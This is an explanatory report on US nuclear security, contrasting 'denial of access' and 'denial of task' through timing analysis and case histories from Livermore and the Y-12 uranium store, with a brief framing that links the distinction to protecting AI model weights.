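# Denial of access and denial of task in nuclear security, and whether the distinction carries over to AI model weights

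## What is the difference between denying access and denying the task?

Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear weapons, materials and plants against theft and sabotage. In the United States, the Department of Energy oversees the laboratories and factories that design and build the country's nuclear weapons, and writes their security rules. Armed guards, known as the protective force, defend the sites that hold weapon-usable material and can work to either of two standards. Denial of access means stopping attackers from reaching the material. Under denial of task, the guards must stop attackers from completing the theft or sabotage, even if they reach the material.

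The distinction may also be useful for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Developers need to protect weights because anyone who copies them can usually run the model. Encryption may serve the same purpose as a heavy container around plutonium if it leaves a thief with a file that will not run. Whether the comparison holds depends on exactly what the two nuclear terms mean.

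### The material and the attacker

Special nuclear material is the US legal term for plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium. The government sorts it into four categories by quantity and form, and Category I needs the strongest protection. In the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the order in force since August 2026, Category I includes every assembled weapon, two kilograms or more of plutonium metal, and enriched-uranium metal containing at least five kilograms of uranium-235. The thresholds are higher for oxides and solutions. Smaller lots can also matter because an attacker might combine several into a Category I quantity, which security planners call roll-up.

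Attackers may want to steal this material or to cause harm with it where it is. The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Special Nuclear Material and Vital Equipment*, an archived order, defines theft as unauthorized removal from a material access area, a protected area or a shipment. A protected area is a fenced and alarmed zone, and a material access area inside it holds the Category I material. The department's *Safeguards and Security Glossary of Terms* (1995) defines radiological sabotage as deliberately causing a radiological incident with an unacceptable effect on health, safety or the environment.

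No site can plan against every imaginable attacker, so officials define in advance the adversary a site must be able to defeat. This official description is called the design basis threat. Under the 2026 order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, uses it as a baseline. The department's other branches develop their own account of the attackers' numbers, capabilities, equipment and tactics. All time estimates in security planning depend on these assumptions about the attackers. If officials assume the attackers have better tools, the estimate of how long a wall will delay them falls, even though the wall is unchanged.

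### Detection, delay and response

Detection is the first of physical protection's three functions. The Department of Energy's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft of requirements for contractors, combines intrusion sensors with tamper-indicating devices, surveillance, material accounting and nuclear measurements. Wind and lightning can also set off alarms, so someone has to work out what caused an alarm before the guards know they face an attack. For that reason, the Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) called for two continuous fences around a protected area, with a clear strip at least six metres wide between them where sensors and cameras have an unobstructed view.

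Delay is whatever slows the attacker down. Some barriers, such as walls and vault doors, are always in place, and others, such as smoke or foam, are deployed only during an attack. The 2021 order required mechanisms to delay "access, removal, or unauthorized use". This is a wider aim than keeping people out, because removal and unauthorized use happen after an attacker reaches the material.

Response is the job of the protective force, whose guards must reach the right place, interrupt the attackers and defeat them. The Department of Energy's 2021 order tied the three functions together by requiring enough delay around a material access area for a "timely response", which it defined by comparing the attackers' task times with the responders' timelines. The new order cancelled the 2021 order in August 2026, but requirements already written into contracts stay in effect until they are formally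 changed. The comparison of times does not depend on which order is in force.

### Four strategies on one timeline

In an attack on a fixed site, sensors detect the attackers, who then reach the target, complete their task there and, if they are thieves, leave the site. Travel time is how long they need to reach the target, and dwell time is how long they must spend there to complete the task. Each protection strategy applies to a different part of the attack.

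| Strategy | What the guards do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of access | Stop the attackers short of the target | After detection, before travel time runs out |
| Denial of task | Stop attackers who have reached the target from completing the theft or sabotage | Before dwell time runs out |
| Containment | Keep attackers who have taken material from leaving the site with it | After dwell time, before the attackers cross the site boundary |
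| Recapture | Retake a building or material that the attackers hold | Whenever the attackers have gained control |

Recapture can overlap with denial of task. Attackers who barricade themselves inside a vault may still be working on a container when the guards arrive, and the guards then have to assault the building to stop them from finishing. For denial of access and denial of task, guards would prefer to fight from positions they already hold, while in recapture they attack a position that the intruders are defending. The Department of Energy's 1995 glossary had a separate term, offensive combative personnel, for officers with pursuit and assault duties.

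### How official usage varies

The Department of Energy's 1997 draft used the single word "denial" for what the terms "denial of access" and "denial of task" separate. Denial was the first in a range of strategies, followed by containment, recapture or recovery, and pursuit. Contractors were to use it where unauthorized access created an unacceptable risk of Category I theft, or gave someone the chance to disperse or detonate nuclear material or to assemble an improvised nuclear device on the spot. The rule is based on access, but the harms it lists are completed tasks, so it is somewhat unclear whether guards must stop attackers before they reach the material or only before they finish with it.

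In the same draft, containment was meant to prevent the removal of Category II or larger quantities that could roll up to Category I. Recapture, recovery and pursuit applied only if denial or containment failed. The draft also used "denial" in a different sense, to mean keeping explosives, firearms and chemical or biological agents out of a facility.

Later documents are no more consistent in their terminology. A Department of Energy qualification standard (2003) requires safeguards and security staff who work in physical security to learn interdiction, interruption, recapture and denial as separate terms. By 2021 the Department was using "active and passive denial systems" to mean equipment, and wanted sites to install delay mechanisms at target locations so that they would rely less on recapture. This is close to denial of task under another name, since delay mechanisms at the target only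 slow attackers who have already reached it.

The meaning of "recapture" has also shifted. In the 1995 glossary, it meant regaining custody of a weapon or material from unauthorized people, and "recovery" meant finding and regaining something already removed from the government's control. Neither definition included retaking a building, though in practice guards may have to do that first. The Department of Energy's *DOE M 470.4-7, Safeguards and Security Program References* (2005) cancelled that glossary and has itself since been archived. The manual's online successor, the *S&S Policy Information Resource*, cautions that some terms are defined differently in different subject areas and that the definitions impose no requirements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the international body for nuclear cooperation, defines terms for its own guidance separately in its *Nuclear Security Glossary*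 (2020).

The 2026 order doesn't name a denial, containment or recapture strategy. Instead, contractors develop a protection strategy for each site, and a federal official approves it as part of the site's security plan. Pursuit is the only older strategy the order still names, as the Department of Energy still wants procedures for guards who chase suspects across jurisdictional lines. A reader who sees "denial" in a security document therefore needs to check which point in the attack it refers to.

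### The two timing conditions

Call the travel time R, the dwell time D, and the time the guards need to arrive G. Both clocks, the attackers' and the guards', start at detection. The conditions are then:

- Access is denied if G < R.
- The task is denied if G < R + D.

A guard force that arrives in time to deny access also arrives in time to deny the task. The two strategies differ only when the guards arrive after R but before R + D, which is too late to deny access but soon enough to deny the task.

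G is longer than the "response timeline" that the Department of Energy defined in 2021 as the time a responder takes to get from a ready position to a response location. G also includes the time operators spend assessing the alarm and calling out the guards.

At a hypothetical site, sensors at the fence detect an attacker who needs 480 seconds to reach the target. Operators take 100 seconds to assess the alarm and send the guards, who need another 500 to get into position and therefore arrive at 600 seconds. By then the attacker has been at the target for 120 seconds, so the site has failed to deny access. If the task requires 240 seconds at the target (the dwell time), the attacker would finish at 720 seconds, and the guards deny the task with 120 seconds to spare. If it requires only 60, the attacker finishes at 540 seconds and the guards are 60 seconds too late. The site can deny the task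 only if the dwell time is more than 120 seconds. To deny access, it would have to add more than 120 seconds to the attacker's route or cut the guards' time by the same amount.

Delay on the route has the advantage of counting toward both denial of access and denial of task, while delay at the target counts only toward denial of task. But attackers choose their route, so a site that relies on route delay has to provide it on every path they might take. Delay at the target works against every path, because they all end there.

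Late detection can undo the result without any change to the barriers. Suppose the sensors at the invented site's fence miss the attacker, and a sensor further in raises the alarm halfway through the journey, with 240 seconds of travel left. Even with the longer dwell time, the attacker finishes 480 seconds after the alarm, and the guards still need 600. The delay from the barriers the attacker had already passed did not help the guards, because they had not yet been alerted.

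The conditions also treat each time as a single number, but no real guard force responds equally fast every time. If the guards at the invented site sometimes need 600 seconds and sometimes 750, a margin of 120 seconds will be too small when they take 750. A cautious planner would check whether the inequality still holds with a slow response and a fast attacker.

Guards must also defeat the attackers once they arrive. In the 1997 draft, the Department of Energy asked for guards who could "contain, interrupt, and/or neutralize" adversaries within the required response times. Guards interrupt attackers by arriving in time and making them stop working, and neutralize them by defeating them. If the guards at the invented site interrupt 90 percent of detected attacks and win 80 percent of the fights that follow, they stop 72 percent of detected attacks. More dwell time helps the guards interrupt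 more attacks but does little to help them win the fights. Guards can meet the timing condition with two minutes to spare and still lose the material if they cannot get past the attackers' covering fire.

### Where the target begins

The line between travel time and dwell time is less obvious than it looks in the formulas. The Department of Energy's *Access* defines access to a nuclear explosive as closeness that gives someone the opportunity to divert, steal, tamper with or damage it despite the controls around it. On one reading, a person standing next to a locked container that they cannot yet open does not have access to what is inside.

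Whether the invented site denies access depends on where the target begins. Suppose that 150 of the attacker's 240 seconds at the target go into opening a container. If the attacker reaches the target on arriving beside the container, R is 480 seconds, and the guards, who arrive at 600, have not denied access. If the attacker reaches it only when the container is open, R is 630 seconds, and the same guards have denied access. R + D is 720 seconds either way, so the answer for denial of task doesn't change. A claim that a site denies access is therefore hard to judge without knowing where the target begins. The worked example above uses the stricter definition, in which an attacker beside the container has already reached the target.

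### Theft and sabotage

A thief has to carry the material away, which gives the guards another chance. In the invented case with 60 seconds of dwell time, the attacker has the material in hand at 540 seconds. If the way out takes another 300 seconds, the attacker crosses the site boundary at 840. Guards who arrive at 600 have failed to deny the task, but they have four minutes to contain the thief if they head for the way out and not the empty vault. Under the archived order's definition, the theft may already have happened by then, because the material has left its material access area, but containment still prevents the loss of the material from the site.

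A saboteur may be able to complete the task at the target. If the same 60 seconds were enough to cause a release of radioactive material, the release would happen at 540 seconds and the guards would arrive a minute later, too late to prevent it. In the 1997 draft, the Department of Energy accordingly ended its range of strategies for radiological sabotage with mitigation, which means limiting the consequences, while its range for theft ended with recapture, recovery and pursuit. An attacker who plans to assemble an improvised nuclear device inside the building can also finish there, even if the first step is to seize material as a thief would. Planners therefore need a separate dwell time for each task an attacker might attempt at a target, and a site that can stop a theft there may still respond too slowly to stop sabotage.

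Some thefts do not fit the timeline. The Department of Energy's 1995 glossary lists protracted theft, in which someone takes material on repeated occasions. If no single removal sets off an alarm, neither clock starts, and the first sign of the theft may be a gap in the material accounts.

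## When is letting an attacker reach the material already a failure?

Letting an attacker reach the target is already a failure whenever the quickest catastrophic act there takes less time than the guards still need to arrive. At the invented site described above, the guards arrive 120 seconds after the attacker reaches the target, soon enough to stop a theft that takes 240 seconds. If the same attacker could cause a catastrophe within 30 seconds of arriving, the guards would be 90 seconds late. As the dwell time D shrinks toward zero, the condition for denying the task (G < R + D) becomes the condition for denying access (G < R).

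The Department of Energy (DOE) applied this reasoning to the risk that attackers might assemble an improvised nuclear device from material they found at a site. *Nuclear Security* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a detailed public account. DOE controlled information about this risk so tightly that some sites knew nothing about their own exposure. Outsiders can therefore only treat the risk as a premise of the policy. Where the premise applied, DOE might require guards to neutralize attackers before they gained "hands-on access" to the material.

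For nuclear weapons and test devices that terrorists might steal, DOE required only denial of task. Loose material could need a stricter strategy than a finished weapon, likely in part because some warheads carry "sophisticated locking devices". George Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily that this difference came up in a later dispute over DOE policy. Where DOE expected thieves to carry material away, it required containment with recapture.

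### From containment toward denial

In 2001, most sites run by DOE's cleanup office relied on containment. Some weapons sites denied access, and others planned to interrupt attackers who had already reached the material. On October 3, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, the Secretary of Energy issued a classified directive ordering every site to plan a move to denial.

The sites never fully carried out the directive. GAO blamed the expected cost, which some sites put at between $30 million and $200 million, and confusion over what "denial" meant. A security official at one site estimated that the directive called for as many as 30 full-scale mock attacks a year to test the new strategy. Guards were already working long overtime on the extra checks DOE had introduced after September 11.

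The design basis threat of May 2003 replaced the directive and defined denial of access and denial of task separately. A site's strategy now depended on what it held and what attackers would probably want to do with it. A site with material but no weapons could use containment with recapture unless the Secretary designated it as having an improvised nuclear device concern, in which case it had to adopt denial of access or denial of task. The policy therefore allowed denial of task even where an improvised nuclear device was the concern, presumably if attackers would need long enough at the material for guards to intervene. A team of weapon designers and security specialists briefed senior officials on each site's vulnerability in March 2004, but the Secretary had not yet designated any sites when GAO reported the next month.

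GAO objected mainly that sites with assembled weapons or test devices had to prepare for a substantially larger attacking force than sites that held only material. DOE's security office relied on its own experts, who thought terrorists would find a finished weapon more attractive. DOE's independent inspectors disagreed, because the worst outcome was a nuclear detonation in either case, and GAO sided with them. GAO asked DOE to reexamine the rule, and DOE promised only to consider the recommendation. Money had also influenced the number of attackers that sites had to prepare for. Some officials called the policy the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to meet.

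The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog group, had been pressing DOE for stronger protection. After the Secretary announced in May 2004 that DOE would reconsider the design basis threat, POGO's executive director was cautiously optimistic in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Government Reform Subcommittee*. DOE adopted a larger threat that October and, as GAO noted, gave sites until October 2008 to prepare for it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, a report on DOE's energy and science sites, it was uncertain whether DOE could by then complete changes such as creating an elite guard force.

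Auditors later found that the upgrades were behind schedule. A DOE security official replied, in American City & County's *Auditors Find Nuclear Site Security Upgrades Are Lagging*, that the work under way was "further enhancements" to some of the country's most secure facilities. That may well have been true, but it did not answer the complaint that sites would miss DOE's own deadline.

In 2008 DOE replaced the design basis threat with a Graded Security Protection policy, tailored to the risks at particular sites. Lobsenz reported POGO's objection that sites guarding the same uranium and plutonium should not have different requirements. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) had made a similar criticism a year earlier. It compared DOE with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates privately owned nuclear facilities, and found that the two had different requirements for protecting weapons-grade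 material. GAO wanted a common threat policy. The commission refused, saying that the two agencies oversee different types of facilities, according to World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites*.

The term "design basis threat" has since returned, but the public rules no longer specify when guards must deny access, because DOE's 2026 order leaves the strategy to each site's security plan. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for Enhanced Plutonium Facility Utilization* (2026), a facility's security category determines the guard force and infrastructure it needs. The category therefore indicates how much protection a facility has, but not at what point its guards must stop an attacker.

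### The 2008 exercise at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is about 50 miles east of San Francisco. TIME (2008) reported that it held roughly 2,000 pounds of plutonium and weapons-grade uranium that year. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008) put the population within 50 miles of the laboratory at about seven million and called it the most significant security threat of any such facility in the country.

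NNSA had decided in October 2007 to remove the most sensitive material. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009) explains that DOE therefore let the laboratory keep working to the 2003 threat policy, which was less demanding than the 2005 version used at most other sites. NNSA spent the money for planned security upgrades on removing the material instead. The laboratory still had to maintain denial of task until the material was gone.

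DOE's Office of Independent Oversight tested the guards against a mock terrorist force in April 2008, and they received the lowest possible rating. GAO reported that they communicated poorly, fought badly as a team and failed to go to their assigned fighting positions, while their commanders struggled to direct them. The site's security plan relied on an armored vehicle with a multi-barreled machine gun, but the weapon had numerous technical problems. The people running the exercise also failed to tell participants about some simulated events, such as explosions, which might have affected the result.

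Accounts differ on whether the attackers got the mock material. TIME's sources said the attackers quickly overpowered the defenses and reached it. Some of Lobsenz's sources said the attackers gained control of it, but others familiar with the exercise denied this. Under denial of task, reaching the material would not in itself have been a failure, but gaining control of it would have been much closer to one, because the guards' job was to stop the attackers at that point.

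An NNSA spokesman called the initial results "disappointing" but argued that the attackers had inside information and other advantages that a real force would be highly unlikely to have, according to Today's Nuclear News' *Livermore lab fails terror test* (2008). This is only a partial defense, because DOE's threat policy routinely assumed that an insider might help the attackers. Physics Today's *DOE officials detail security concerns at labs* reports that the inspectors called the guards' lapses "shocking".

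The laboratory mostly blamed its budget, which it believed could not fund every security activity, whereas the inspectors thought it had enough money and staff. It also rated each of the inspection's findings as a low or negligible risk, because a worst-case attack was unlikely and its security systems overlapped. NNSA headquarters officials blamed a lack of training. Before the inspection, the laboratory had not held a full exercise since December 2006, although DOE required one every year.

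Routine checks had not revealed how weak the guards were. Six months before the inspection, NNSA's local office had rated the laboratory's security satisfactory in every area. The laboratory had also reported completing all the required tests of the armored vehicle, but those tests measured how quickly officers could reach and position it, not how well the gun would work in an attack.

The guards later succeeded in four full-scale exercises, two in August 2008 and two in November. The extra drills increased overtime by 30 percent and left a $5.5 million gap in the 2009 budget, which NNSA filled. It was uncertain whether the improvement would last, because inspectors had found weaknesses in the guards' training and command in 2002, seen a good performance in 2006 and then found the same weaknesses again in 2008.

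### More guards, stronger buildings or fewer sites

A site that relies on guards has to keep paying for them. The extra security measures after September 2001 cost each site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime, and one site had to postpone buying weapons for use against armored vehicles because of the expense. GAO cited a finding by DOE's inspector general that the long hours left guards tired and reduced their training. Heavier weapons can also be hard to test and train with. Safety and security concerns kept Livermore's officers from testing the machine gun at the plutonium facility, and environmental concerns kept them from training with it at a nearby range.

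Stronger buildings cost more up front but can give the same number of guards more time. One site bought safes that resist fire and explosions, and DOE later built a fortified uranium store at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A strong building protects only what is inside it, so the cost rises with the number of places that hold material.

Removing the material avoids both costs at the site it leaves. POGO argued for removing it from Livermore in March 2008, a month before the failed exercise. NNSA had already begun moving material out in 2006, so POGO's argument was mainly about how quickly to finish and how to protect the material in the meantime. NNSA (2008) acknowledged that the country kept too much weapons material at too many sites. The agency had cleared one area of Los Alamos National Laboratory by 2005, according to its *Sensitive Nuclear Material Out of Los Alamos TA-18 Facility* (2005), and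 it cleared Sandia National Laboratories in 2008. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008) reports that the agency aimed to have the material at only five sites by 2012.

GAO reported that Livermore expected removing its special nuclear material to cost $41.3 million over five years, not counting inflation or unexpected problems. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012) gives expected security savings of about $30 million a year, and about $15.2 million in bonuses for guards who stayed until the end. About two years of savings would cover both the removal and the bonuses. This calculation leaves out whatever other sites spent to receive and guard the material.

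Budget rules could make it harder to compare the cost of consolidating material with the cost of adding guards. In 2004, DOE had no official estimate of the total cost of its new threat policy. A DOE budget official told GAO that the initial figures left out the cost of closing facilities and moving material because those expenses fell outside the security program. An official comparing the two options would have needed to add up several budgets.

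On September 21, 2012, NNSA announced that it had removed Livermore's Category I and II material. Plaue (2012) told a federal safety board in *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012* that the main motive was to reduce security costs.

Consolidating material does not guarantee that the sites receiving it will protect it better. Most of what NNSA removed from the Los Alamos area went to the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada, where guards also failed to stop a mock attack in one exercise. In The Record-Courier's *Mock attack at Nevada Test Site exposes deficiencies*, an NNSA spokesman said that the agency had since added guards, changed procedures and expanded training. Moving material also exposes it on the road, and Livermore alone planned to ship more than 250 packages.

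The need for plutonium research also remained. In its May 2026 *Amended Record of Decision for the Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement*, NNSA decided to raise Livermore's plutonium facility from Category III to Category II. NNSA expects the change to take about five years, compared with possibly decades for a new facility. It plans new fences, concrete walls, a second alarm station and about 245 more staff, only some of them in security. In *Momentous change enables more plutonium at Livermore Lab*, Tri-Valley CAREs calls on NNSA to retract the decision, partly because the public had no chance to comment on a draft.

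The decision does not make Livermore a Category I site again. But GAO noted in 2009 that someone could credibly combine the smaller quantities of Category II material there into a Category I amount. NNSA has assessed the facility's vulnerability to attack but is keeping the assessment secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the guards will have to deny access, deny the task or only contain a thief.

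## How do vault walls and heavy containers buy time?

Walls, doors and heavy containers delay attackers by giving them more work to do before they can steal or damage nuclear material. Security engineers call these permanent obstacles passive barriers, to distinguish them from temporary ones such as smoke or foam.

Attackers who break into a storage building usually have to get through its outer shell and a vault door, then free a container from a rack. If the target begins beside the container, as in the worked examples above, the shell and door lengthen the travel time R, while the rack and container lengthen the dwell time D, so only the shell and door help guards deny access.

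### The uranium store at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons and holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. In October 2006 the uranium was in five masonry and wood-frame buildings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Post-9/11 Security Standards Not Being Met at Uranium Facility*. The newspaper estimated the amount at 189 metric tons, while the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) put it at 400 to 500.

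DOE had decided in 1998 to build a modern store, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that reviews safety at DOE's nuclear sites, said the facility's mission was to store uranium for the next 50 years. The $549 million building was finished in 2008, but Scientific American (2008) reported that two years of testing remained. NS Energy reported that the first uranium arrived at the end of January 2010 and that the facility was expected to save about $26 million in security costs.

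The shell is about 300 feet by 475 feet, with floors, walls and a roof of reinforced concrete. It stands on 30 feet of solid concrete attached to bedrock, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility*. Engineers designed it to withstand earthquakes, 200-mile-an-hour winds, the impact of a small aircraft and a flood from two nearby storage tanks. The safety board's staff had noted two large water tanks uphill in a report sent to DOE by the board's chairman, Conway (2002). The design requirements are for safety, but thick concrete also slows intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General investigated a 2012 intrusion in which three trespassers reached the outside of the building, with the concrete still between them and the uranium.

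A vault delays attackers only as long as its weakest surface does, because they can choose where to break in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore defines a storage vault as a windowless enclosure whose walls, floor, roof and doors all delay forced entry. The door is the hardest part to design because staff must open it every working day. Y-12 describes its security doors as the latest technology but does not publish how long they would delay an attacker.

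A vault can also keep attackers in. In the record of a March 2005 hearing, *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2005), NNSA head Linton Brooks said that before 2001 guards could counter a theft by trapping the attackers in a weapons vault. This containment worked only against attackers who wanted to escape. Brooks said NNSA had since shifted to denying attackers any access to nuclear weapons, a stricter standard than the denial of task that GAO had described a year earlier.

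Inside the store, racks hold drums and a heavier container called a rackable can storage box. Each box has six cavities, each holding one metal can with up to 20 kilograms of uranium metal or oxide. An empty box and its steel base together weigh about 746 kilograms (McCarthy, *NCS design and evaluation of new high-density storage containers*). Most of the weight is a ceramic containing boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps prevent a chain reaction between the cans. McCarthy presents the ceramic as a nuclear safety measure and does not mention theft, but the total weight is also far more than a few people can carry.

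Weight delays only a thief who has to move the whole container. A thief who can open it faster will take the contents and leave the container behind, so the lid and lock need to take at least as long to open as the container takes to move. Fastening the container to a rack or the floor adds another step, because the thief has to free it before lifting it with a machine.

Containers can also serve as walls. While the new store was under construction, Y-12 arranged large containers into what Brooks called "de facto forts" around the areas of greatest concern. These containers lengthened R because they stood in the attackers' path, but would have lengthened D if the uranium had been inside them.

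### Above ground or under an earth berm?

The original design was a concrete bunker with a berm, or mound of earth, covering the top and three sides. DOE approved it in February 2000, according to the summary of the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Design of the Uranium Storage Facility at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2004). The design followed an existing building at another site, and Brian compared it to the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada. Guards would have had fewer approaches to cover because only one side was exposed.

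BWXT, the company running Y-12, wanted to drop the berm. It believed that without the weight of the earth, the building would not need a special foundation to survive an earthquake, which would remove a likely cause of delay. It also expected lower lifetime costs and a building that would be easier to adapt to a greater threat. NNSA's local office recommended the above-ground design in November 2001.

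The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded in March 2004 that the new design was unlikely to achieve any of these aims. The building had to be 75 percent larger, with almost twice as much concrete, to provide an adequate barrier without earth. Earthquakes were a problem for the lighter building too, and its foundation would cost almost $6 million more than the original one and take twice as long to build. These changes and extra equipment added at least $25 million to construction costs. The above-ground building also needed up to four times as many guards, at a cost of up to $3.6 million a year, or $177 million over 50 years.

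The evidence on security was less clear. Experts from Sandia reviewed both designs in September 2001 and found them adequate, but judged that the new one "was not as effective as the berm design." NNSA then spent a year improving the new design. Sandia reviewed the improved version in December 2002 but did not compare it with the bermed one, so there was no way to tell whether it had become as effective. Brian told Congress that the Inspector General had found the new design would reduce security, but the auditors had written only that it would not improve security.

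NNSA agreed to reevaluate the project's cost, schedule, safety and security before any major earth-moving. But it disputed the $25 million figure and expected the review to confirm its choice. The store was built above ground.

NNSA had some reason to doubt the figure. The auditors compared a 1999 estimate for the bermed building, adjusted for inflation and overhead, with a 2003 estimate for a design that had gone through eight major revisions. Costs often emerge during revisions, and the bermed design had been through fewer. POGO reported that by October 2006 the project's estimated cost had risen from $97 million to more than $500 million. The difference between the two designs was small compared with that increase, and a bermed building might have overrun its estimate as well.

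The cost of guards is a stronger argument for the berm, because a site pays it every year. In a letter to the Secretary of Energy, POGO (2006) argued that guards at the above-ground building would have to defend four walls and a roof instead of a single face, and would need twice as many people. It cited Ronald Timm's estimate that defending it would cost $250 million more over 30 years. That is about $8.3 million a year, more than double the Inspector General's figure, even though POGO expected a smaller increase in the number of guards. The size of the extra cost is therefore uncertain, but both estimates favor the berm.

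NNSA wanted the building partly to reduce its dependence on guards. Brooks told Congress that the agency could not afford to add "more guards and more guns" indefinitely. An above-ground building gives guards a better view, and the Y-12 National Security Complex points out that officers in its corner towers can see in all directions, but those towers need officers to staff them.

DOE excused Y-12 from meeting its threat policy until the store was ready. Y-12 had 527 guards in 2006, and Peter Stockton, who co-wrote POGO's report, told the Los Angeles Times that it needed 800. A Y-12 spokesman replied that an asteroid was more likely to hit Oak Ridge than terrorists were to have "the access and time" to build and detonate a nuclear device there. POGO asked why, if that were true, DOE had adopted a denial strategy and was spending an extra half a billion dollars a year on the risk.

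The same argument continued over the Uranium Processing Facility, a companion building where staff will work on the uranium. POGO asked for a berm or an underground building in 2006, but NNSA again chose to build above ground. Dennett and Stockton repeated the criticism in *Uranium Processing Facility* in 2013. The new facility is now late, and GAO reported in 2025 that Y-12 might need 9212, an old processing building, until 2035. The store's walls cannot protect uranium while staff are processing it in another building.

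### Why one lifting machine can matter more than the number of attackers

The dwell time depends on whether attackers can work at the same time. Suppose they want 12 containers, and one person can free a container in three minutes. Three people working at once free four containers each and finish in 12 minutes. If every container needs the same lifting machine for the full three minutes, the attackers have to take turns, and the job takes 36 minutes.

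In the invented vault, extra attackers help only if they do not have to wait for the machine:

| People | No machine needed | Machine needed for one minute of the three | Machine needed for all three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 minutes | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 6 | 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 12 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |

The 14-minute figure assumes that each container takes two minutes of preparation and then one minute on the machine. The machine is idle for the first two minutes and then runs continuously for 12, one minute for each container. Three people are enough to keep it running, so a fourth would not save any time.

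More generally, suppose that n containers each take t minutes of one person's time, including s minutes on a single machine. A team of k people needs at least nt/k minutes for the labor, and the machine needs at least ns minutes. The dwell time cannot be shorter than the larger of these two numbers:

D ≥ max(nt/k, ns)

Adding people reduces only nt/k. Once nt/k falls below ns, attackers can finish sooner only by spending less time on the machine or bringing another one. DOE raised the number of attackers in its threat policy several times after 2001, but where the machine is the bottleneck, a larger team would not finish the work at the target any sooner. It would, however, have more people free to fight the guards.

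The extra time can decide the outcome if the first guards to arrive lose. Suppose the thieves reach the containers eight minutes after the alarm. Three thieves working without a machine finish 20 minutes after the alarm. If they have to share one machine for the full three minutes per container, they finish 44 minutes after the alarm. Reinforcements who arrive at 30 minutes would be too late to deny the task in the first case, but would arrive 14 minutes before the thieves finish in the second.

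These times assume that the thieves need all 12 containers. If two are enough, the queue for the machine lasts only six minutes. A saboteur who does not have to lift anything would not queue at all. The times also assume that the attackers cannot bring a second machine or manage without one, which depends on the equipment the site's design basis threat allows them.

The three-minute estimate may also be wrong. Planners have traditionally built their timelines from the fastest times achieved in tests. *Risk-Informed Access Delay Timeline Development*, a Sandia paper by Osborn, Brooks and Thompson, combines expert judgment with small sets of test results to produce a range of likely times for each task. If some of the 12 containers in the invented vault take a little longer than three minutes and others a little less, the differences partly cancel out. But if practiced attackers need only two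 minutes for each one, the total falls from 36 minutes to 24.

### What the barriers cost the site

The same barriers slow down the site's own staff. If inspecting each container in the invented vault requires the lifting machine for three minutes, checking all 12 also takes 36 minutes. Buying more machines would make inventories faster, but unless staff locked the extra machines away somewhere else, attackers might be able to use them too, which would give guards less time to respond.

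A site still has to monitor material after sealing it in containers. *Container Design Concept*, part of a DOE standard for storing uranium-233, another weapon-usable form of uranium, requires inventories, audits and surveillance of stored material. It relies on non-destructive measurements, which reduce the need to open the packages. At Oak Ridge, the boxes themselves may also need checking, because their ceramic has to keep enough boron and water to absorb neutrons. *Measurements of Water and B4C Content of Rackable Can Storage Boxes* describes a way to measure the boron and water using neutrons and gamma rays, which staff could repeat during a box's working life.

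Moving material into a stronger building also takes time. The Y-12 National Security Complex announced in October 2006 that it had moved more than 600 uranium items in 240 containers, a job it had begun the year before. Exchange Monitor reported in 2015 that workers had to seal material in cans before it could go into the new store.

Thick walls and heavy boxes are hard to change when the work changes. The store later had to take more uranium from other sites. This uranium typically arrived in smaller canisters than the boxes were designed for, so the boxes were not full. McCarthy proposed a new box with 12 smaller cavities that would fit in the same space. When Y-12 needed 800 more storage positions, workers had to bring steel beams into the finished building and install them. In the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Storage added to HEUMF*, the project manager called the logistics difficult.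 Construction inside a high-security fence can cost four to six times as much as construction outside it, according to an estimate reported by ENR in 2026.

Fire rules can conflict with security more directly. A building with few openings is hard to break into, but also harder for workers to leave and firefighters to enter. Early plans for the store relied on sealing the building after a fire. In December 2002, Conway (2002) sent the Department of Energy (DOE) a staff review that found the plan rested on doubtful assumptions and made no provision for recovery afterward. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2003) replied the following April that it had dropped the approach and changed the safety controls. By June 2011, after the store had opened, NNSA's local office had told the contractor to look into reevaluating the fire controls, according to DOE.

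Heavy containers can add to the fire risk because staff need machines to move them. McCarthy considered a fire that starts when two industrial trucks collide in a storage bay. Heat can drive water out of the ceramic, making it less effective at preventing a chain reaction. Earlier analysis suggested that such a fire could dry the ceramic to a depth of about five centimeters. In McCarthy's calculations, the boxes exceeded the safety limit only if all the ceramic dried out.

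Part of the difficulty is that safety engineers start with possible accidents, while security planners start with the official threat policy, as the Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety and Security Management (ISSM)* (2014) explains. Either group can therefore approve a change that causes problems for the other, such as a stronger door that slows an evacuation. The department responded by having the two groups control changes jointly.

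Despite these costs, ordinary barriers may still be the cheapest way to add delay. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Delay Technologies* (2024) concluded that sites could probably save significant amounts of money by improving the design of traditional barriers. It also said that some active systems could be effective, but warned that they bring continuing costs and new risks.

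## How do smoke, foam and other activated barriers work?

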